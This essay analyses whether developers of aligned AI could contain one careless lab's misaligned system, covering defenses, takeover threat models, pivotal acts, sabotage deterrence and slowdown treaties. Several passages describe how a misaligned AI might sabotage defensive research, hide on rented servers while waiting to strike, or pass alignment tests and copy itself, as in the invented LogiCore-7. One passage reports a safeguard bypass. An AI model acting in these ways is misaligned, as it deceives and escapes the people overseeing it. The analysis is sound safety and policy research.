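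He also describes a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal with safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the defenses in place. Better defenses would widen it, because a system would need to be more capable to be dangerous. But there may be no sweet spot, or progress may be so fast that developers pass through it before they can do much.

Better security everywhere would also protect the careless company's data centers from anyone trying to shut them down remotely. That could undermine some proposals for restraining AI projects, which Carlsmith notes rely on rivals being able to sabotage one another with cyberattacks.

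The systems building the defenses might themselves be misaligned, as the researcher Abram Demski noted in reply to Kokotajlo's post. In *AI 2027* all the best AIs are on the same side, so they could fail to produce any defense that threatened their plans, or produce a bad version. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought developers might catch them by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed a very good idea, the developers would have evidence of sabotage and could train against it.

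Kokotajlo wasn't convinced, and compared the AI to OpenAI. He thought OpenAI could neglect reforms that would limit its own power because outsiders can't agree on whether this is sinister. An AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden replied that a developer's whole staff has more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company that distrusted its AI, but he had imagined one where the leaders trusted it and only a few employees were worried. So Davidson's test could be useful, but mostly to a developer that is already suspicious enough to run it.

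### Whether anyone builds the defenses in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was among the first to warn about misaligned AI, has a simpler objection. If defensive AI stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions chatbots can encourage, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in fast defenses. He hadn't read Buterin's reply when he wrote this, and two examples don't establish a rule, but they fit a familiar pattern of acting late. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer, for instance, after scientists had found the damage. Acting late can still work when a problem grows over decades, but people might not get the chance with a misaligned superintelligence.

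Some developers say they intend to build defenses early. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that defense will be a primary focus of the company's deployment. Pachocki wants powerful aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. This plan partly answers Yudkowsky, but OpenAI can't make hospitals replace their old computers.

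Buterin proposes making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. In the invented case, the operators of the data centers that the fifth company's system broke into could owe damages, so they would have a reason to improve their security even if nobody had told them about that company. Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible damage far exceeds what an owner or operator could pay. Buterin also concedes that it doesn't solve the problem of militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

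The criticism he found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. Building good defenses might take half a century, but superintelligence could be only about six years away. If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, large AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of work done complacently.

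## The case that one capable misaligned system is enough

Even a century's worth of defensive work could leave a gap, and a capable misaligned system might need only one. If so, it hardly matters how many careful developers have aligned systems, because everyone would still lose once a single hostile system found the gap.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%. But these estimates include cases where nobody solves alignment, so we can't infer from them how worried either man would be if four companies succeeded and one failed.

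### What the attacker has going for it

The case rests partly on the claim that defenders have to cover every gap. A post in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that an AI can't protect a house by waiting for attacks to arrive, because another AI could cut off the electricity or fry the defender's processor with a laser. Thiessen concludes that the defender would have to monitor and control a very large part of the world, possibly all of it. That seems too strong for the electricity, since a battery in the basement helps no matter who cuts the power. But the owner has to think of the battery beforehand, along with everything else the house depends on.

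An attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose a hospital's network is badly exposed on one day in a hundred, at random. An attack on an arbitrary day has a 1% chance of finding it exposed, but an attacker who can see when it is exposed can wait, with about an even chance of getting such a day within ten weeks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar point in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, comparing misaligned AIs to rebels before a civil war, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to band together and win. People might notice warning signs and still have little time between the first open fighting and defeat.

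Waiting works only if nobody finds the system in the meantime. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit people to rent servers for it, so that the operation would look like a small trading firm to outsiders.

Defenders also have to keep society running while they protect it. The four careful companies can't ask the world to turn off the internet for a year, but the fifth company's system can wreck a power grid regardless of the harm to hospital patients. That system also needs electricity, however, so if it acts to preserve itself, it has less freedom to destroy things than this argument implies, at least until robots can run the power plants.

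The hardest claim to assess is that a very capable system would find methods nobody prepared for. Karnofsky summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of what a superintelligent system might do, including designing a better version of itself, manipulating people, and developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet powerful enough to defeat armies. If the system is much better at science than everyone else, defenders can't list its options in advance. In the invented case, the four companies' systems could probably discover many of the same methods, but they would still have to guess which ones to prepare for.

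### Many ways in, or many layers in the way

In their July 2025 post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto and SammyDMartin turned the claim about single successes into what they call the *single domain theorem*. They argue that if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the defense fails, however good it is elsewhere. Their domains include hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology.

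This is a theorem only in a loose sense, because the conclusion follows from the meaning of "sufficient". We'd like to know which domains, if any, are sufficient. Otto and SammyDMartin say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain, though they think the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon might be enough. They also give speculative estimates, as they call them, of who has the advantage in six areas and how AI could help each side.

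| Domain | Balance in 2025 | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Designing new pathogens quickly | Faster detection, vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Computer security | Moderately favors offense | Finding and exploiting flaws, copying itself | Proving software correct, fixing flaws automatically |
| Public information | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Propaganda on a large scale | Checking claims, tools against manipulation |
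| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | Personal advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, faster response, stronger infrastructure |
| Economic niches | Uncertain | Earning resources, legally or illegally | Occupying the niches first |

Suppose that five domains are each sufficient for a takeover, and that defenders have a 95% chance of holding each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five hold is

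0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Defenses that look good one at a time would therefore fail somewhere 23% of the time. The overall chance of success also can't be higher than the chance in the weakest domain. If defenders made four domains perfectly secure but had only a 60% chance of holding biology, their overall chance would be 60%. And if there were a 10% chance of a sixth domain that nobody had thought of and nobody could defend, perfect defenses in the other five would give them only a 90% chance.

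Now suppose there is one domain to defend, with three layers of defense in it. Against an engineered virus, these might be DNA suppliers that refuse suspicious orders, tests that catch an outbreak early, and filters that clean the air in buildings. Each layer fails 20% of the time, which is four times as often as the defense of each domain above. But the attacker has to get past all three, and if they fail independently, the chance of that is

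0.2³ = 0.008,

or 0.8%. A real defense would probably need layers in several domains. If five sufficient domains had one such layer each, all five would hold only about 33% of the time. With three layers each, they would hold 96% of the time.

Safety engineers call layered defense the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack may have no hole that goes all the way through. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend this approach, so they don't take their theorem to mean that defense is hopeless. They tell a story about LogiCore-7, an invented AI that passes its alignment tests despite a hidden drive to control the network it runs on. It puts spare copies of itself in nearby systems and calls this fault tolerance. Security software and outside monitoring detect the pattern, and people shut the system down before it can consolidate its position. The story illustrates how layers could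 work, but it isn't evidence of how often they would.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, and shared causes change the two results in opposite directions. Suppose a quarter of each layer's failures come from a flaw that all three layers share, perhaps because they rely on the same AI model. Each layer still fails 20% of the time, but now all three fail together at least 5% of the time, more than six times as often as before. With separate domains, a common cause helps the defenders, as it does with repeated releases. If the five domains always held or failed together, they would all hold 95% of the time, not 77%. A clever attacker makes the layers less independent, because it can study all of them and look for one method that gets past them all.

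People who disagree about containment often have the same five domains in mind but differ on whether a misaligned AI must get past the defenses in just one of them or in all of them. To show how layered defense might break down, Otto and SammyDMartin describe a short route to takeover. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey. But the AI has to complete every step and make its threat believable, so defenders who reliably block any one of these steps stop the attack. On this route, strong defenses against hacking can make up for weak defenses against persuasion, and vice versa.

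In Buterin's imagined epidemic of 2042, air filters and masks similarly make up for the failure to keep the virus from appearing. This works only if the attacker has to get past the strong defense. Filters do nothing against an attack on the power grid, and they may not help against a virus either if the attacker can switch them off remotely. If many of the other domains depend on computer security in this way, raising its chance of holding from 95% to 99% could be worth much more than the same improvement elsewhere.

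### Outnumbering humanity

Karnofsky argues that a takeover wouldn't require brilliant new methods. Systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if there were very many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so anyone with the computers to train one can afterwards use them to run a huge number of copies. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. Then

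10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computing used to train such a system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, so they might soon number in the billions. These figures rest on assumptions about a future system, but the argument requires only that training take far more computing than running a copy.

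In the invented case, the argument mostly favors the careful side. If each company had used 10³⁰ calculations for training, the four careful ones could use the same amount of computing again to run 1.2 billion copies for a year. The fifth company's system could run 300 million copies if it kept all of its developer's computing, and far fewer if it had to run on stolen servers. With a thousandth of its training computing, it could run 300,000. If the careful companies used only 1% of their copies for defense and left the rest working for customers, they would still have 12 million defending, or 40 for each of those 300,000 hostile copies.

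Karnofsky was writing about a different situation, in which he supposed that people consistently build AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and so balance one another, and replied that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That is a good answer if all the AIs are on the same side, but if most are aligned, they add to the human total.

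Aligned systems might fail to contain a misaligned one even if they greatly outnumber it. By Karnofsky's comparison, 300,000 copies of the misaligned system would be more workers than Intel or Google employed, and it could assign all of them to building one weapon. If a single weapon is enough for a takeover, the attacker needs only enough workers to build it, however many the defenders have. The case from numbers then depends on the case from domains.

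Caution could also reduce the careful side's advantage. Karnofsky considers a world where people restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman has described as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies, earn money through human allies, and rent more computers with little competition from other AIs. If the four companies reacted to danger by holding back their systems while the fifth company's kept spreading, the four companies' 1.2 billion copies would not be running. So careful developers may need to prepare their defensive systems before an emergency, even if they hold back everything else.

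### Several AIs and a bargain without people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that having several powerful AIs would help. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider whether AIs that need rules among themselves would also respect human property. They aren't sure there would be several comparable AIs, since one might make a breakthrough and dominate the rest. If there were several, the AIs might build a joint successor to pursue their combined goals, or find a way to merge.

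*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of the bargain Yudkowsky expects. In it, the AIs read one another's code, agree on terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect to win by fighting, and adopt a shared set of goals that reflects the agreement. According to the essay, a real bargain would probably go less smoothly, because an AI's values may not fit an explicit formula and the AI might lie about what code it is running.

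People couldn't take part in such a bargain on equal terms. Yudkowsky and Soares think we couldn't check an AI's mind for honesty, or tell a fair design for a joint successor from one that would cheat us. The AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as people don't think a man is stealing when he takes eggs from his own hens. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge and give them most of the property. It would be strange to expect the mice to stay in power, even though nobody could say when the human residents would take over.

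This is a good argument against relying on several misaligned AIs to keep one another in check. Their bargain might still collapse, since people could offer any one of them a better deal for exposing the others, but relying on that would be very risky. The argument is weaker if four of the five AIs are aligned, because those four could inspect the fifth on our behalf and reject terms that left us with nothing.

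Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the four companies would have aligned systems. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, also from the supplement, they write that today's researchers have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence, however well they mean. On this view, all five systems in the invented case would be misaligned. Their pessimism about containment therefore comes largely from pessimism about alignment, and someone who thinks alignment is feasible can reject much of it without believing that defense is easy. A Lawfare review of the book treats how hard alignment is and whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as separate open questions.

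### How much the attacker has to achieve

Killing everyone is harder than it may sound, even for an attacker that needs to succeed only once. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try to.

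Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, but a few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if the AI could get them produced without being stopped.

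Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. If the AI had an independent 50% chance of having each, it would have about a 6% chance of having all four. That figure is probably too low for a very capable system, because whatever makes it good at taking over chemical plants is likely to make it good at hiding and at running machines without human help. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because he thinks people care too much about its benefits to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe.

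The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It also argued that an AI can take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had won control could kill everybody later by whatever means it liked.

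The Observatory is right on the second point, at least about containment, which fails long before the last person dies. But the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could plainly bomb other cities. Even so, other countries kept fighting and eventually freed the Dutch. A system on stolen servers would have to build a comparable threat and then make it work against every country that might resist. It would probably need to cause destruction somewhere between Rotterdam and extinction, which is a very wide range.

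A commenter on the reply thought that the Observatory had unfairly switched from extinction to loss of control, and that it should have named a method RAND had missed. That request seems reasonable, though failing to name one is weak evidence about what a system smarter than its critics could find. According to the Observatory, the RAND study also assumed that an AI would need widespread, generally capable robots to carry out an attack with a new pathogen. The commenter thought this was probably wrong because they suspected existing drones could already spread one, and the Observatory pointed out that an AI could hire people.

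## The case for stopping the careless project before release

People who favor preventive containment think a lead in aligned AI is most useful while rivals are still behind. If the fifth company never finishes its system, nobody has to predict how that system would attack or what it might do with stolen servers and hired help. The four careful companies' systems could help inspectors find the fifth company's project, or help a government write and enforce an order to close it, before the project could fight back. Once the fifth company has a comparable system, the careful companies would have to defeat it.

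| | Preventive containment | Reactive containment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, or the project's own managers | Owners of computers, security firms, police, armies |
| When | Before the developer finishes or releases the system | After the system has begun to act |
| On what evidence | Forecasts, test results, signs of a large training run | Break-ins, missing money, copies on other people's servers |
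| With what authority | A new law, a treaty or force, since the project may have broken no rule | Often existing criminal law, though it may stop at the border |
| What a mistake costs | A safe project closed, perhaps a war | Outages if the alarm was false, possibly a catastrophe if the response came too late |

The greatest weakness of prevention is the difficulty of getting good evidence that a particular project is dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and inspectors flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. They will flag 18 dangerous projects and 98 safe ones, so about five in six of the projects they stop would have done no harm. That could be acceptable if stopping a project means a month of extra tests, but it would be terrible if it means bombing a data center.

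### Obedient AI and the first strike

Some people think prevention would be necessary even if every developer succeeded at alignment. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because obedience looks easier to build than good values and because people who run AI projects like power.

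The first owners of an AGI could try a *pivotal act*, a single decisive action that keeps everyone else from building dangerous AI. If progress is fairly slow, their AGI would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then watch everyone closely, because it wouldn't be able to do something as clean as sending out tiny robots to melt rivals' chips. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and Herd thinks the owners may not dare to try it. If they don't, more and more groups will get AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody orders one to hide, build robot factories underground or in space, and attack when it is strong enough.

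Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. When the game is repeated, players can punish a traitor in the next round, but there is no next round if the first strike wins. The risk of a strike also grows with the number of players. Herd notes that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine participants. If each owner of an AGI had an independent 2% chance of striking in a given year, the chance of at least one strike that year would be about 17% with nine owners and 64% with fifty.

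So the fifth company could be dangerous even if its system obeyed every order, because its owner might give a terrible one. A misaligned system would be another actor that might strike first, and it wouldn't need an owner willing to order the attack.

Herd considered alternatives in which a few owners with similar values might carry out a pivotal act together, or a coalition of AGIs might watch for dangerous projects, perhaps using encryption to protect people's privacy. He thought a handful of governments could live with one another's AGIs for a while, but not indefinitely. After two days of discussion, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use as little force as possible.

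Herd also quotes the researcher Eli Tyre on when somebody would need to act preemptively. Tyre's conditions concern whatever technology ends up deciding conflicts between powerful AIs. It must favor either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody must be able to develop and use it either cheaply or quietly. If it favored defenders, careful developers could safely wait. If it were both expensive and conspicuous, they could see an attack coming and respond.

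Tyre finds these conditions plausible because of what he calls adverse selection. Attackers choose their weapons, so they will look for one that meets the conditions. If there are 20 possible weapons and each has an independent 10% chance of meeting them, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. This reasoning is weaker if many of the weapons need the same conspicuous resource, such as a huge data center, because watching for that resource would then cover most of them.

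### If a first strike would work, why not a pivotal act?

Herd says that whoever attacks first will probably win, and that a pivotal act would be very difficult. One reader argued that these claims contradict each other, because a first attacker wins only if it can stop anyone from building a new AI that displaces it, and stopping them is a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't hold on to its victory either.

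Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but replied that a successful act can still be difficult and bloody. Decent people would therefore put it off, and the delay could make it bloodier. He came to think the biggest problem was that the worst owner tends to move first, because a good person wouldn't start by telling an AGI to "hide and create a superbrain and a robot army."

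The reader is right that Herd can't treat victory as easy for attackers and impossible for everyone else. But a careful developer has to stop rival projects and leave people alive and reasonably free afterwards. An attacker that doesn't care about that has more options, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to build a rival. So even if a first strike would work, there might be no acceptable pivotal act that would.

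Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that planning such an act could also do harm long before anyone attempts it. If a company intends to use its AI to shut down everyone else's by force, other companies and governments have good reason to fear it, so they will be less willing to cooperate with it and more tempted to race it. Critch also thought that people who argue for pivotal acts fail to show why the first company with a powerful AI should stop dangerous projects alone, even if the world needs them stopped. That company could instead show others what the technology can do and help them agree on rules.

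This objection seems strong against announced plans and somewhat weaker against a last resort, since Herd's owners might face the choice without ever having planned for it. But a company's rivals can't easily tell a last resort from a plan, and the fifth company might cut its testing further if it thought the other four were preparing to destroy its work.

### Who may switch off somebody else's AI

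The law also limits how the four careful companies can stop the fifth. They can refuse to do business with it, warn the authorities, or publish evidence that its tests are inadequate. In most countries they can't lawfully break into its data center to ruin a training run, even if they use an aligned AI to do it. A well-aligned AI will refuse to help if the people overseeing it intend to obey the law.

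Aligned AI therefore helps less with prevention than one might expect. A government that wants to close the fifth company's project can already send police to the building. If no government wants to, the other four companies don't gain the right to close it themselves by having a more capable AI. Aligned AI could still help by finding the project or by making the case for closing it.

The law is more useful after release, when the misaligned system has done something illegal. The owner of a hacked server can remove the intruder or hire someone else's AI to do it. If the owner refuses, usually only the police can step in, and only within their own country. The police have grounds to act in the invented case because the system breaks into servers within a week, but they would have none against a system that gained its power through honest business and legal persuasion, even if it was heading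 for a takeover.

Governments could give the careful companies' systems to police forces or armies, or pass laws that let defensive AI do more. Either would reduce the defenders' disadvantage of obeying rules that the attacker ignores. But an AI with the legal power to disable other people's computers is dangerous if it is misaligned or if it faithfully serves a government that wants to silence its critics.

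### Restraint and sabotage by states

State action can be much less dramatic than a pivotal act. Carlsmith uses the term *capability restraint* for people's ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. AI could help with this in many small ways. A company's managers might decide to wait if they had better forecasts, and AI negotiators might find deals that rivals would accept. Engineers could use AI to design chips that report how their owners use them, or inspections that check whether a project obeys the rules without exposing its secrets. The most extreme options are cyberattacks and military force against a dangerous project. Carlsmith thinks enough modest steps by different people could have the same effect as one decisive act, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

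He also considers when to use restraint if people will tolerate only so much of it. A pause should be more useful once AI reaches his "sweet spot", because the AI can then use the extra time for safety research. But early restraint may make later restraint easier, because governments get practice and set up the mechanisms for it. He thinks people are right to be skeptical of a developer that races to the edge of danger while promising to stop at the last moment. He thinks long global pauses look hard enough that he wouldn't rely on restraint alone.

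Rivals might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that makes a bid for AI dominance may lose control of its AI, which endangers everybody, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and a country that expects sabotage may not start. Sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a training run to missile strikes on a data center.

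Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that the leading powers are therefore already in a position to stop one another's projects. To keep this situation stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to place data centers far from cities, and to let rivals see what happens inside. Against terrorists and small hostile states, they propose other measures, such as tracking AI chips and protecting model weights from theft.

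This could work against a careless project without a treaty. But a threat deters only people who know it applies to them. The fifth company doesn't think its system is dangerous, and foreign intelligence services may not see a firm that is short of money as seeking dominance, so they might ignore the project that most needs stopping.

Critics also doubt that deterrence would work between great powers. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that rivals can't see one another's progress well enough, that there is no clear line at which to attack, and that sabotage might not delay a project for long. Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an unmistakable missile launch. Because AI training is gradual and largely secret, a saboteur has to strike first and guess how far the rival has progressed.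 Hendrycks and colleagues' call for openness about data centers partly addresses this problem, though rivals who could agree to that might be able to agree on limits too.

### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a leading AI model away from its users within hours. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defending software, and Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the company received an order under export control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users'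 nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both versions for all customers.

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

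Two weeks of negotiation followed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

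If Anthropic's account is right, the order was an expensive false alarm. The company had an interest in saying so, but it reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and it complained that this order came without one. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers.

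Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. But this was a fairly easy case compared with stopping the fifth company. The government was worried about hackers misusing the model, and nobody suspected the model of pursuing its own aims. The order came three days after release, and Anthropic was easy to find and obeyed at once. The order also restricted who could use the models, which would not stop copies that had already escaped. Anthropic had the best safety grade of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. Officials acted on the evidence that reached them, and a company that does little testing and lets few outsiders test its models may produce less of it.

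### Slowing everyone down

One government can't order a careless company in another country to stop, so some proposals start with the United States and China. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends this "Plan A" but doesn't predict that it will happen.

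Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but isn't listed as an author, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centers, and move them to sites that both countries can inspect. AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

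Under this plan, companies keep developing AI, but below a ceiling that both governments raise together. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human geniuses. The developers don't assume that these systems are aligned, so they keep them in sealed data centers and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. They also use the systems to work on alignment. The fifth company could still compete, but it couldn't train a system above the ceiling without chips that inspectors had missed.

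Going too slowly has its own dangers. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Chips and training methods also improve, so a system that once needed a data center the size of a city might eventually need only a university's computers, and inspectors could then no longer find every project. *AI 2040* therefore treats the agreement as a way to gain perhaps a decade or two.

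A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thought even that was optimistic, because researchers might publish a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal penalties for sharing such ideas. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to such limits if the political will appeared. Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments learned of such a method, since each could then run superintelligences in secret.

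*Plan A by AI 2040* warns that if the deal collapses after years of building data centers, the race that follows could be much faster than the one it prevented, because AI would have far more computing power to use. A half-kept agreement could therefore be worse than none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further and ban research toward superintelligence. It describes the agreement as technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concedes that the political will doesn't exist. Kokotajlo is similarly realistic about Plan A, telling Axios in *First look* that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to people who probably won't listen.

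On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used *People must remain in control of the future* to call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would therefore hold back the careful companies' best defensive AI systems as well as the fifth company's system.

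Such limits need a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a floor that each developer would promise not to go below until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

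Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is a poor limit by itself. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game the measure, or keep improving their systems without crossing the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

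There is some evidence on how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. Companies under a cap would probably try harder to get around it, which could make the slowdown smaller.

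Halving the speed could still be valuable, but only if the cap applies to everyone. Pachocki's version relies on each developer to adopt the limits voluntarily. If the fifth company declined, it would catch up faster while the other four kept their promise.

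## How large a lead the careful developers would need

The further behind the fifth company is, the less it matters that it keeps going. If it needs two more years to build a dangerous system, the other four have time to test their own systems properly and help people fix their software, but two months probably isn't enough.

Let *L* be the careful developers' *capability lead*, the time between the day they reach a dangerous level of capability and the day the careless developer reaches it. They need *A* months to make their own system safe enough to use, *D* months to develop defenses with its help, and *P* months to get those defenses installed. They finish in time if

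*L* > *A* + *D* + *P*.

The delay *A* is part of the *alignment tax*, the time, money or performance given up to make a system aligned. The *usable lead* is the time left after this delay, *L* − *A*.

Suppose the four companies are six months ahead. They spend three months on alignment and one month developing defenses, then everybody else needs six months to install them. That makes ten months, so the fifth company's system arrives four months too early, when installation is only a third complete. The numbers are made up, but installation could easily be the slowest step. An AI can write a software fix quickly, but a hospital may take months to apply it, and air filters have to be manufactured.

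The four companies could close the four-month gap by starting the defensive work four months before anyone has a dangerous system. They would use weaker models, which can already look for software flaws and are easier to trust because they aren't dangerous yet. Cutting installation from six months to two would also close the gap, as would a chip shortage that delayed the fifth company by four months. A combination of smaller changes would be enough too, such as starting two months early, cutting installation by a month and delaying the fifth company by a month.

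Skipping alignment is the tempting shortcut. It would shrink the gap from four months to one, but then there would be five careless companies.

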